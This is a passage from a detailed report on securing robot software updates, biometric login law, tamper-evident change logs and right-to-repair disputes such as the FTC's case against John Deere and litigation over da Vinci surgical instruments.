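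The site gives up some control in return. A technician's personal phone may also hold a spouse's fingerprints, and the robot's software cannot identify whose finger unlocked the phone. For the riskiest changes, a site might issue its own security keys and watch each technician enrol.

### Consent from workers

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but the worker must give it freely, and regulators doubt that workers can usually refuse their employer. Consent is more credible if workers who refuse can use a card without disadvantage. An employer may instead rely on a national law or collective agreement that permits the processing and protects workers. In 2020, the Dutch regulator fined a company €725,000 for using employees' fingerprints to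 record attendance.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company, before it collects a fingerprint or face scan, to state in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep the data, and to obtain a written release. An employer may make that release a condition of employment, which would undermine consent in Europe. But workers can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

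In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. For 50 technicians who log in four times a day, 250 days a year, this could have meant 50,000 violations and $50 million in damages. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, which reduces the figure for negligence to $50,000. The Act also has an exception for information collected for health care operations, which a warehouse could not use. The same court held in 2023 that this exception applied to fingerprints that hospitals collected from nurses to open medication cabinets.

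On-device matching reduces the legal risk too. In 2022, an Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Apple over face and fingerprint data because the data stayed on users' devices and under their control. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a GDPR exception for checking a person's identity when that person alone controls the biometric data or the means of checking it. A warehouse that issues security keys with built-in fingerprint readers, and lets anyone use a PIN instead, would be in a much better position under both laws than one that keeps 50 templates on its server.

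## How the robot checks and records a change

Even when the right technician has logged in, the file or part they bring may be out of date, damaged, made for another model, or altered on the way. The robot's software therefore has to check the change separately from the person, and it should leave a record that an inspector can use later.

### From the maker's build to the robot

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot wants to replace version 5.1 of its control software with version 5.2. A build server turns the programmers' code into the file the robot will run. After testers try the file, an authorized employee signs it. A careful maker keeps the secret signing key in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures but does not release the key. An intruder on the build server then cannot copy the key, though they may be able to request a signature while they have access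 to the server.

The signature also covers the file's metadata, a short description that gives its version number, size, fingerprint and the robot models it suits. The package's route to the robot does not have to be secure, because the robot's software makes its own checks on arrival:

1. Does the signature match the maker's public key?
2. Do the file's size and fingerprint match the metadata?
3. Is the file meant for this model, with this hardware?
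4. Is the version at least as new as the oldest one the robot may run?

The fourth check is necessary because the maker's signature on old software remains valid. Without this check, an intruder could reinstall version 4.0 and bring back a flaw that the maker has since repaired.

If the file passes, the robot's software waits until the robot is parked and has enough charge before installing it. Many devices have two storage areas. The installer writes version 5.2 to the spare area and leaves 5.1 untouched, so a power cut damages only the copy not in use. The robot then restarts in 5.2. If 5.2 fails to start several times or fails its self-test, the robot goes back to 5.1.

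The installer should raise the oldest permitted version to 5.2 only after the new software has been shown to work. If it does so earlier, the robot will reject the older version it needs for recovery. Automatic recovery responds to software that crashes, but a version that starts normally and brakes slightly late will probably pass the self-test and not trigger recovery.

### Secure boot

Someone who opens the robot and directly rewrites its memory bypasses all four installation checks. Secure boot guards against this by repeating the signature check every time the robot starts. Each startup stage checks the next before running it.

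The first stage is a small program in processor memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. The chip also holds the fingerprint of the maker's public key. The first-stage program checks the signature on the boot loader, which checks the operating system, which checks the programs that drive the robot. If a check fails, the robot should start the last good version of its software or stay still with its brakes on.

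How much checking a machine needs depends on how exposed it is. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard known as prEN 50742, has four security levels for safety functions, from 0 for completely isolated systems to 3 for systems that attackers are likely to reach, such as those connected to the internet. It requires secure boot only at level 3, while a checksum at startup is enough at level 1. A checksum is a number calculated from a file, so it reveals accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters the file can calculate a new one.

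Secure boot generally stops a robot from running firmware that someone has altered in storage. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a guide from a machine safety consultancy, claims more broadly that manipulated firmware has no chance of running on such a machine. But secure boot does not find mistakes in genuine software, which an intruder may exploit after the robot has started. It also would not have protected the Shark vacuum cleaners, because the faulty permissions were in the cloud service.

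### Splitting the power to sign

If one key approves everything, whoever steals it can send any software to every robot the maker has sold. Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicles, therefore divides signing among several roles, so that the theft of one key need not compromise the whole system. Uptane defines four:

| Role | What its signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Root | Which public keys are valid for every role, and which are no longer valid |
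| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each software file |
| Snapshot | Which files the maker released together |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available |

The maker has to sign with the Timestamp key often, so it usually keeps the key on a connected server, where it is easier to steal. A thief who has only that key may be able to hide a new update for a while but cannot approve altered firmware. The maker rarely signs with the Root key and can keep it in a safe. The Snapshot role prevents a thief from combining a new braking program with an old scanner program that does not work with it.

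Uptane also uses two repositories. The image repository holds all approved software, while the director repository chooses what each vehicle should install. A vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if both repositories approve it. In Uptane's example, a supplier signs new software for a brake controller and sends it to the carmaker. The carmaker adds it to the image repository, with notes on which other software it needs or conflicts with, and updates the director's database.

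A maker can also require several signatures for one role. Uptane developed from The Update Framework (TUF). Repository Service for TUF, a tool based on the same framework, lets the operator set both the number of keys and the number of signatures required, according to its *Architecture Design* documentation.

Suppose each of three keys has an independent 1% chance of theft. If two signatures are necessary, a thief needs exactly two of the keys or all three. The chance of this is

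3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery rarer still, but the maker could then no longer sign anything after losing one key. The table assumes that each key also has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Arrangement | Thief can forge an approval | Maker can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
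| Any one of three keys | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three keys | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

These figures depend on the keys being independent. Three keys give little more protection than one if they are on the same server, if the same administrator can reach them all, or if their security modules have the same flaw. If there is a 0.2% chance that one break-in exposes all three, the risk of forgery when two signatures are required rises from 0.03% to about 0.23%.

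An intruder who changes the software before it is signed doesn't need the keys, because three honest employees may approve the altered file. Something similar happened in 2020 to SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. Intruders altered its product during the build, and customers received the altered version with a valid signature. Split keys help against this only if the signers check independently, for example by building the file on separate computers and comparing the fingerprints.

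### How carmakers manage updates

Most robot makers can choose their own update process, but road vehicle makers have less freedom. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), known in English as UN Regulation 156, covers cars, lorries, trailers, tractors and some towed farm equipment if they allow software updates. It applies to many automated taxis but not to the warehouse robot.

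The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its whole system of managing updates. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority, describes an audit in which officials assess the system and interview the people involved. In the EU, the rule has applied to some new vehicle types since July 2022. Since 7 July 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose manufacturer sends updates after registration that affect their approved characteristics.

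Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that should receive it and check the update against those vehicles' last known hardware and software. It must also assess whether the update affects any system that an authority has approved, such as the brakes. For each update, UNECE requires a record of its purpose, the systems it may affect, their configuration before and after, and confirmation that the update has passed its tests.

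An identification number connects the software to its approval. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79. The number starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's number for that software version. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the manufacturer's register.

According to the English text in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a vehicle that receives updates over the air must also be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails, and it must have enough power for both the update and the recovery. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update changes and afterwards whether it succeeded. If an update requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only when someone with that skill is present or in control.

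Regulators are still working out whether the same authority should issue both the management certificate and the vehicle approval. Germany proposed this in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. It had reported a case in which splitting the work between two authorities caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Britain replied that such a rule would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities.

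Regulation 156 would suit many robots outside its scope, because most of it concerns knowing what is installed and being able to undo a bad update. It is less useful to an owner who wants to install software from someone other than the manufacturer, because it is written for updates that the manufacturer supplies.

### What a signature says about a learned model

A learned model reaches the robot as a file of numbers, which the maker can sign like any other file. As with the signed speed cap, the signature shows who approved the file but not how the model will behave, for example when a person in dark clothes steps out from behind a pallet.

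Only testing can provide evidence that a new model detects people reliably, and the precision of that evidence is limited. Suppose the model detects the person in all 3,000 of its test scenes. If the scenes are independent and typical of the warehouse, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 people per shift would miss about one every five shifts. This is a good reason to let the laser scanner stop the robot regardless of what the model has detected.

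The signature also has to cover more than the model. The robot may ignore a detection unless the model's confidence is above a threshold, and that threshold is often stored in a separate settings file. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 could make the robot miss many more people without any change to the signed model.

A maker can sign a test report that includes the model's fingerprint. The site can then confirm that its robots run the model the maker tested, but this does not confirm that the test conditions resembled the site's aisles. Regulation 156 requires confirmation that an update has passed verification and validation, but sets no minimum score for a pedestrian detector. It is therefore sensible to install a new model on a few robots first and compare their behaviour with that of the rest.

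### Pairing and calibrating a new scanner

A replacement part needs similar checks. Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot uses parts pairing, which means a replacement works fully only after the maker's system approves it for that robot. A technician who replaces the laser scanner might then go through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The robot's software reads the scanner's model and firmware version and rejects unsuitable ones | Safety |
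| Authenticity | The scanner uses a secret key to prove that it is genuine | Safety and security |
| Pairing | The maker's server approves this scanner's serial number for this robot | Control over who can do the job |
| Configuration | The technician loads the protective zones | Safety |
| Calibration | The technician measures the scanner's position and angle, and the software corrects for them | Safety |
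| Validation | The technician places a test object in each zone and confirms that the robot stops | Safety |

Calibration matters because no two scanners sit in exactly the same position. If a scanner points two degrees too far to the left, the far edge of a three-metre protective zone moves about 10 centimetres to the left, leaving a strip on the right uncovered. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to design parts so that dangerous fitting errors are impossible or, if that isn't possible, to mark the parts with instructions.

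The authenticity check has a safety purpose, since a counterfeit scanner may react too slowly, but the scanner and the robot can complete it on their own. Once the software has confirmed that the scanner is a genuine and suitable model, having the maker's server approve its serial number does not make the person in the aisle any safer. Server approval lets the maker refuse both stolen parts and independent repairers.

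The robot's software could block driving until the scanner has passed calibration and validation, whoever did the work. This would address makers' fair concern that, without pairing, somebody who isn't competent might do the calibration. Regulation 156 takes a similar approach to sensors by specifying a skilled person rather than an employee of the manufacturer.

The law often leaves this choice to the maker, although some US states restrict parts pairing for certain products. UN Regulation 155, UNECE's separate rule on vehicle cybersecurity, leaves physical and digital replacement parts to other legislation. The Machinery Regulation requires automated machinery to have a connection for diagnostic equipment, but the connection is of limited use to an independent repairer who cannot obtain the software that goes with it.

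### When the maker closes or loses its keys

A robot can usually keep running without its maker's secret key, because secure boot needs only the public one. But a maker that has lost the secret key cannot sign a repair for a newly discovered flaw. If the maker has closed, its pairing server may also be gone, in which case the warehouse cannot replace a failed scanner, even with a genuine new one.

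A maker with several Root keys can recover from the loss of one. The holders of the remaining keys sign a new list that replaces the lost key, and robots accept the list because it has enough valid signatures. They can replace a stolen key in the same way, though a robot that is offline keeps trusting that key until it receives the new list. The key fingerprint in the processor is harder to replace because it is permanent. Some chips have room for several fingerprints, so the maker can retire one and use another.

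A robot that depends on its maker's cloud service can stop working if the maker closes. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that relied on the company's cloud service to hold conversations. In December 2024, after a funding round failed, Embodied announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working when the service ended. Former staff then developed OpenMoxie, a program that lets an owner's computer replace the cloud service.

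The robots were built to connect to Embodied's servers, so OpenMoxie alone was not enough. While those servers still worked, the company sent an update that let a robot connect to an owner's computer instead. A robot that missed the update could not switch this way. Keeping the robots working therefore depended on the company cooperating in its last weeks, which a buyer cannot count on.

Before buying, a warehouse can ask for better protection, such as escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and a signing key and releases them if the maker closes. Someone could steal this extra key, so escrow works better if the third party holds only one of several required keys and the contract provides for the release of the others after a closure. The maker could also promise a final update that lets owners approve software and parts themselves. In either case, the owner still needs someone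 who can write and test the software.

### The evidence that EU law requires

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require new machines to record changes. The duties are in Annex III, which sets out design and construction requirements. Point 1.1.9 covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate changes to safety-critical software and data, and point 1.2.1 covers control systems.

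| What the machine must record or show | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of interventions in its software or configuration, legitimate or not (1.1.9) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evidence of interventions in hardware that gives access to safety-critical software (1.1.9) | Not stated | Not stated |
| The software it needs to operate safely (1.1.9) | At all times | Not limited, and "easily accessible" |
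| A log of interventions and of each safety software version uploaded after sale or first use (1.2.1) | Five years after the upload | A national authority, on a reasoned request |
| Data on safety decisions by software in autonomous machines whose behaviour can evolve (1.2.1) | One year after collection | A national authority, on a reasoned request |

Recording permitted changes is as important as recording intrusions, because a permitted change, such as a higher speed cap, can also contribute to an injury. The record may also help show whether someone has made a substantial modification.

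The European Union limits the use of the five-year log and the one-year data to demonstrating that the machine meets Annex III. Point 1.2.1 does not give the owner, an injured worker or an independent repairer access to them. Point 1.1.9 does not limit the purpose of its evidence, but it also gives no one a right to see it.

### What the draft standard would add

The Regulation does not define an intervention or specify what a log entry must contain. The draft standard prEN 50742 is meant to fill these gaps. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, circulated the draft for comment from December 2025 to 27 February 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a final version was in its last vote by 5 October 2026. That version may differ from the earlier draft. Even if it passes, a machine that follows it will be presumed compliant only once the EU has officially listed the standard.

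In the December draft, CENELEC defines an intervention as an action or event that changes software or data and thereby modifies or interrupts the machine's operation. Opening a safety gate or replacing a control module with an identical spare does not count, but changing calibration data does. The warehouse's new scanner might therefore appear in the log only because of its calibration and settings.

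The machine must make the record automatically, keep it for at least five years and protect it against tampering. The instructions must explain how to read the record. If it is in a binary format, the maker should document the format so that anyone can write a program to convert it. Access is wider than under point 1.2.1, where only an authority can ask for the log.

The draft requires an entry to contain only the type of intervention and something that puts events in order, such as a time or a running counter. The log must also show if someone has deleted it. The draft does not require the name of the person, and it allows a checksum in place of the settings. A robot could therefore meet the requirements with a log that shows its safety settings changed after the 412th start, but not who changed them or that the speed went from 1.2 to 1.8 metres per second.

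A change to the speed cap might not be logged, because the draft concerns software that the risk assessment relies on to reduce risk. If the integrator relied on the cap of 1.2 but the maker did not, the maker may not have designed the robot to log changes to it. Failed attempts to change a setting also don't have to be logged, although a series of them would be a useful warning. A buyer who wants names, dates, and old and new values should ask for them in the contract.

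### Linking log entries together

A log is hard to protect against tampering by someone with an administrator's password. One common method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a number calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use fingerprints about 77 digits long, but a simplified version could multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the number in the new entry and keep the last three digits.

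| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrator sets the speed cap to 1,200 mm/s | 0 × 3 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 200 |
| 2 | Technician raises the cap to 1,800 mm/s | 200 × 3 + 1,800 = 2,400 | 400 |
| 3 | Technician loads scanner configuration 57 | 400 × 3 + 57 = 1,257 | 257 |

Suppose that, after an accident, someone changes entry 2 to make it look as if the cap stayed at 1,200. The calculation now gives 200 × 3 + 1,200 = 1,800, so the fingerprint should be 800, but the log still has 400. If the person corrects that too, entry 3 should end in 457 instead of 257, and so on through the log, so they would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the edit.

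Someone with full control of the robot can do exactly that, and the new chain will be consistent. The edit comes to light only if another party has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 257. (In this simple version, a cap of 2,800 would also give 400. Real fingerprint functions make such a match practically impossible to find.)

Deleting the newest entries also leaves a consistent chain, so detecting the deletion requires an outside copy too. If the robot sends its latest fingerprint to a separate server every hour, a person can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without contradicting a fingerprint on the server.

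Linking log entries cannot reveal an event that the robot never recorded, such as a change made while logging was switched off. It also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. If the robot's clock was wrong, or the site manager used the technician's login, the chain is still valid but contains the wrong time or name.

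## Repair by owners and independent workshops

The checks that keep altered files and unsuitable parts off a robot also affect who can repair it. A technician may have the owner's permission, the right part and the skill to fit it, but a new control unit won't work until someone loads its software. If the maker gives the loading program only to its dealers, the owner has to use a dealer.

The best-documented dispute over such a program concerns Deere & Company's John Deere tractors and combine harvesters, some of which can now work without a driver.

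### The complaint against John Deere

Illinois, Minnesota and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined the case in February. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) counts more than 1.8 million Deere farm machines in the United States, containing 6.3 million electronic control units, small computers that each monitor or run part of the machine. A large tractor can have more than 20.

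Deere's dealers have used a program called Service ADVISOR since about 1999. It reads fault codes, runs tests, calibrates control units and loads software onto them. In 2017 Deere began offering owners and independent repairers a more limited version that could not load software. The first year's subscription cost $3,160. One Deere employee wrote that the price would deter nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

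Farmers often couldn't tell in advance which repairs needed a dealer. Across 14 families of equipment, 2,958 fault codes required a dealer, but only 185 (6%) came with an instruction to contact one. A farmer could pay an independent workshop to look at a fault and then have to take the machine to a dealer anyway. Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour, and independents almost always charged substantially less.

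According to the FTC, even the dealers' program does not let a technician alter Deere's software or read its source code. The program downloads a finished file from Deere's server and installs it. The case therefore concerned only who may install Deere's own software.

In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston refused Deere's request to rule in its favour without a trial. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, he rejected Deere's argument that it could not monopolize repairs because its dealers carry them out, holding that what matters is the power to exclude competitors. He also accepted that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not foresee what those restrictions would cost over its lifetime. He ruled only on whether the complaint made legal sense, and the case ended before any court decided whether its allegations were true.

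### The 2026 order

Deere settled on 8 July 2026 without admitting the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) requires it to offer every owner and independent repairer in the United States repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have, for ten years from the day the judge signs the order. In July the FTC still listed the case as pending, but Deere agreed to comply while it waited for the signature.

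The tools must let users read and clear fault codes, calibrate equipment to factory specifications, replace and reprogram control units, and restart an engine shut down by an emissions fault. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers' right to repair* (2026) confirms that reprogramming includes pairing new electronic parts with a machine. Deere had to provide most of these functions immediately and has until 31 December 2026 to provide the rest, including reprogramming without an internet connection.

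Under a separate requirement for future repair tools, Deere must offer each one to owners and independent workshops as soon as more than 50% of its US dealer locations have access to it. If Deere had 1,500 locations, it could give a tool to 750 of them without sharing it, but would have to share it once one more location had access. The FTC's chairman explains the threshold in Ferguson (2026), *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, saying that a tool available to this many dealers is past the experimental stage and likely to affect competition.

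Deere might try to limit a useful tool to half of its dealers or fewer for years. The FTC could challenge this under the order, because the court must interpret the order in light of its purpose of restoring competition. Deere must also report within ten days if it gives a new tool to more than half of its dealers without planning to offer an equivalent to everyone else.

The order contains no general exception for safety or security. It even requires Deere to let users disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair calls for it. But several provisions limit what a user can do:

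- Deere's software authenticates users and confirms that they may see the details of a particular machine.
- Deere may require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent, as long as it does not make that consent unreasonably hard to get.
- Deere does not have to break any law or regulation, or act against official guidance.
- The test of a necessary tool is whether the machine needs it to work fully "in accordance with factory specifications".

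Because this right refers to factory specifications, it covers repair but not modification. A farmer can demand the means to restore a tractor's original engine power but not to increase it.

### Prices and gaps

Deere must charge "fair and reasonable" prices, which depend on seven factors, including what dealers pay for similar tools and what owners and independents can afford. According to AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?*, its current tool, PRO Service, costs owners from $195 per machine per year and independent technicians $5,995 per year. At the starting price, a farm with up to 16 machines would pay less than it did for a first year of the old, less capable tool. An independent technician pays nearly twice as much as before. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these prices are fair, because the public version of the complaint leaves out what dealers pay.

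Few people use PRO Service so far. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a Wired report that it has about a thousand daily users. That figure understates the number of subscribers, since not all of them make repairs every day, but it is still small compared with 1.8 million machines.

The order covers past, current and future farm equipment that depends on electronics, so it should include a driverless tractor or a weeding robot that Deere sells in 2030. It excludes passenger and goods vehicles for public roads. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* notes that a separate suit covers Deere's construction and forestry machines. A supplier of engines for some Deere models must agree before outsiders can reprogram its control units, and Deere must make its best reasonable efforts to get that agreement. John Deere's *Access all the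 tools you need* lists several forage harvesters among the machines whose Liebherr control units PRO Service cannot reprogram.

### The $99 million class settlement

Farmers had sued Deere themselves in 2022. Neeley (2026) reports in *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* that at least 17 farms from several states brought the cases, and that Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million "with no finding of wrongdoing". Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) says more than 200,000 farmers were affected. If all of them claimed, the average payment would be less than $500 before legal costs.

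Tsai also quotes an estimate from the court papers that farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what they were overcharged, compared with a more typical 5% to 15%. This implies a total overcharge of about $187 million to $381 million. Each farmer's payment will depend on the hours of dealer labour they bought. In Koons (2026), *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement*, Willie Cade of the Repair Association, a campaign group, objects that most farmers know their total bills but not the hours.

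The settlement is not final. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, called the proposal "fundamentally flawed" in *Farmer Fights Deere's $99M Settlement* (Neeley, 2026). Farmers had until 4 December to object and have until 31 December to file claims, and the court will hold its fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (Western Ag Network, 2026).

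This settlement also requires Deere to provide repair tools for ten years. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* judged the FTC's terms far better for future repairs. Deere and the farmers have since agreed that both settlements cover the same repair tools, which removes much of the difference between them.

### Surgical instruments that count their uses

Intuitive Surgical, the American maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, uses software to limit how many times hospitals can use the robot's instruments. The robot's arms hold these small tools, such as scissors and needle drivers, and a chip in each one counts its uses. After a set number, often ten, the robot no longer works with that instrument, whatever its condition. Intuitive's contracts also restrict hospitals from using instruments that an unapproved company has refurbished.

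Independent firms saw a business opportunity in inspecting and repairing used instruments and resetting the count of uses. Restore Robotics sued Intuitive in 2019, and Rebotix Repair sued it in 2020. Both argued that Intuitive's restrictions amounted to an illegal monopoly. Surgical Instrument Service Company (SIS) and a group of hospitals brought their own cases in 2021.

Intuitive argues that cables and joints wear out with use and cleaning, and that it tested its instruments for the stated number of uses. Independent workshops answer that the limit on uses exists mainly to sell more instruments. In 2020 Intuitive raised the limit on some newer instruments to between 12 and 18 uses, which it attributed to better design and manufacturing. If a hospital pays $2,400 for an instrument, raising the limit from 10 uses to 15 cuts the cost per operation from $240 to $160.

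The FDA treats extending an instrument's life beyond its approved limit as remanufacturing, so an independent firm needs the agency's clearance. In 2022 the FDA cleared remanufactured da Vinci scissors from Iconocare Health Solutions, accepting that an outside company could safely extend that instrument's life. The clearance does not cover other instruments or firms that have not submitted evidence.

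SIS took its case to trial in January 2025. After it presented its evidence, the judge ruled for Intuitive because SIS had not proved that there was a separate market for repairing and replacing the instruments. SIS appealed, and in mid-2025 both the appeal and the hospitals' class action were still pending.

SIS and the FTC relied on similar legal theories, but the FTC only had to show that its complaint was sound, while SIS had to prove its market to a court. The products also differ, because a hospital can estimate instrument costs from the stated number of uses per instrument before it buys a surgical robot, whereas a farmer cannot predict which control unit will fail in the twelfth year. Makers who disclose their limits clearly may therefore be harder to sue than makers whose restrictions surprise customers.

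### Which robots repair laws cover

Antitrust cases are slow, and each depends on the facts about one company. Repair laws apply to whole classes of product, but legislators wrote most of them with telephones, tractors or cars in mind. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under 'Right To Repair' Law* (2026) lists eight states with such laws: Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado, California, Oregon and Washington. The table shows how some of these laws, and three from the EU, apply to robots.

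| Law | Robots it reaches | Main robots it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2022 | Powered wheelchairs | Surgical robots and other medical devices |
| Colorado, 2023 | Farm machines | Everything outside farming |
| Colorado, 2024 | Household robots and probably many commercial ones | Cars and most medical devices |
| New York, 2022 | Some consumer robots | Vehicles, medical devices, farm machines, home appliances, and products sold only to businesses |
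| Minnesota, 2023 | Household robots and many commercial ones | Vehicles, medical devices and farm machines |
| Oregon, 2024 | Household robots | Vehicles, medical devices, farm machines and robots for business use |
| Massachusetts, 2012 and 2020 | Road vehicles | All other robots |
| EU vehicle approval regulation, 2018 | Road vehicles | All other robots |
| EU repair directive, 2024 | Very few | Robot vacuum cleaners and all business machines |
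| EU Data Act, 2023 | Most connected robots | Few, but it gives access to data and not to repair tools |

Repair rights are weakest for surgical robots. Powered wheelchairs are the only medical device that several legislatures have singled out for repair rights, because a person whose chair breaks down may be unable to leave home. Washington passed a wheelchair repair law in 2025. These laws are a useful precedent for robots because a powered wheelchair also has motors, a battery and a programmable controller, and a bad repair can injure its user.

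Oregon, Colorado and Washington also restrict parts pairing. In Oregon, a maker may not use it to stop an otherwise working replacement part from functioning, to reduce the product's performance or to display misleading warnings about the part. The ban applies to consumer products made after 1 January 2025. The maker of the warehouse robot could still pair its laser scanners in Oregon, because the robot is not a consumer product.

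Colorado's law seems to reach further into business equipment. In August 2026 Acme Revival, which connects owners with repair technicians, sued Toast, Owl Labs and Blackmagic Design under the law. According to Techdirt, these were the first such suits in the state. The defendants make payment terminals, meeting cameras and film equipment, not robots. If the court accepts that the law covers a restaurant's payment terminal, the maker of a restaurant's delivery robot will find it harder to argue that its product is exempt.

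The EU's repair directive, which member states have had to apply since 31 July 2026, forbids manufacturers from obstructing repairs with contract terms or software unless they have a legitimate reason. But it covers only listed consumer products, and the list includes vacuum cleaners by reference to a 2013 regulation that excludes robotic ones.

The EU Data Act is broader. Since September 2025, users of a connected product have been able to obtain the data it generates and have the maker send the data to an independent repairer. A warehouse could have its robot's braking and fault data sent to a workshop, which might then diagnose a failing motor but would still have no right to the program that sets up its replacement. The user and the maker may also agree by contract to restrict access to the data where that access could undermine the product's security and seriously endanger people.

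### The car mechanics' survey

Car mechanics have had repair laws for longer than most other technicians, so their experience gives some idea of how well such laws work. For *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent workshops across the United States, compared the prices of manufacturers' software, read the contracts and modelled the total cost. They found that about one repair in five needed the manufacturer's software, and that 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked it. The median mechanic estimated that buying the software, downloading it, logging in and waiting took 1.25 hours per repair.

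The model's estimate of the national loss is 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion. This values a workshop's time at roughly $145 an hour, which is plausible. The hours are less certain because they are based on mechanics' estimates of their own delays. If the true delay were 45 minutes per repair, the same calculation would give about $7.2 billion.

All three authors work for organizations that campaign for repair rights. Wiens's company, iFixit, also sells parts and tools. The summary does not give the number of workshops surveyed or explain how the authors chose them, and mechanics angry about software may have been more likely to answer. The 88% also counts workshops that turned away only one car. The survey is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but the $12 billion is better treated as a rough estimate from one side of the dispute.

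It also shows that a legal right to buy software does not make repair easy, because a workshop may have to deal with a dozen makers, each with its own subscription and login. Independent robot technicians could have more difficulty, since there are many robot makers and each may have only a few machines in any one town.

### Injury and tampering

Manufacturers argue that an unqualified repairer could leave a machine in a dangerous state. In *Nixing the Fix*, its 2021 report to Congress, the FTC examined this and several other claims and found "scant evidence" to support manufacturers' reasons for restricting repair. It based that finding on what manufacturers had submitted, much of which concerned telephones and cars. A badly repaired telephone can catch fire, but some robots pose a further hazard because a faulty repair could cause them to drive a 900 kg load into someone.

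There is less evidence about robots. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. In most of them a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. This suggests that repair is dangerous for the person doing it, which is a reason to give every technician the manual and fault codes. Layne's figures do not compare authorized technicians with independent ones.

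Repairers say that nobody has shown independent work to cause more accidents, and this appears to be true. The FDA found too little evidence of a widespread problem with medical device servicing. But this lack of evidence is weak support for the safety of independent repair, because accident reports seldom record who last repaired the machine. If they did, a regulator could compare accidents following independent repairs with those following manufacturer repairs.

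Testing a robot after a repair, which several makers' manuals already require, addresses the danger more directly than restricting who may repair it, because authorized technicians can also make mistakes when they hurry.

Tampering is a better-founded concern. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. Some owners will alter a machine if they gain by it, and a warehouse manager gains from a faster robot. But those truck owners typically used other companies' products and did not need the maker's repair program. A program that only installs the maker's signed files, as Deere's does, gives an owner little new power to tamper.

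The FTC alleged that Deere used this argument as a pretext. It said that one dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and that Deere employees acknowledged official guidance that owners and independent workshops should have the same emissions repair tools as dealers. These allegations never went to trial.

Remote access poses a more serious risk than a cable connection in a workshop. In 2020 Massachusetts voters approved a law giving independent repairers access to cars' wireless data. The federal road safety agency told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, because an intruder might use such access to control steering or brakes remotely. Two months later the agency accepted a version that works only over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth. A similar limit would suit many robots, provided the connection also requires a login, since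 the flaws in Unitree's humanoid showed that being nearby is not enough to prove authority.

### Liability and theft

A maker may fear that an injured person will sue it over somebody else's repair. It can often defend itself by showing that a later alteration caused the injury, but it may have to pay for the defence, and the cause may be hard to prove. A good intervention log would help both the maker and the repairer, because it could show that the scanner's settings changed after the robot left the factory, or that an independent repairer didn't change them.

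US law generally forbids manufacturers of consumer products from making a warranty conditional on the use of their own brand of parts or service, unless they provide these free. This protects the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner but not the owner of a warehouse robot, which is not a consumer product.

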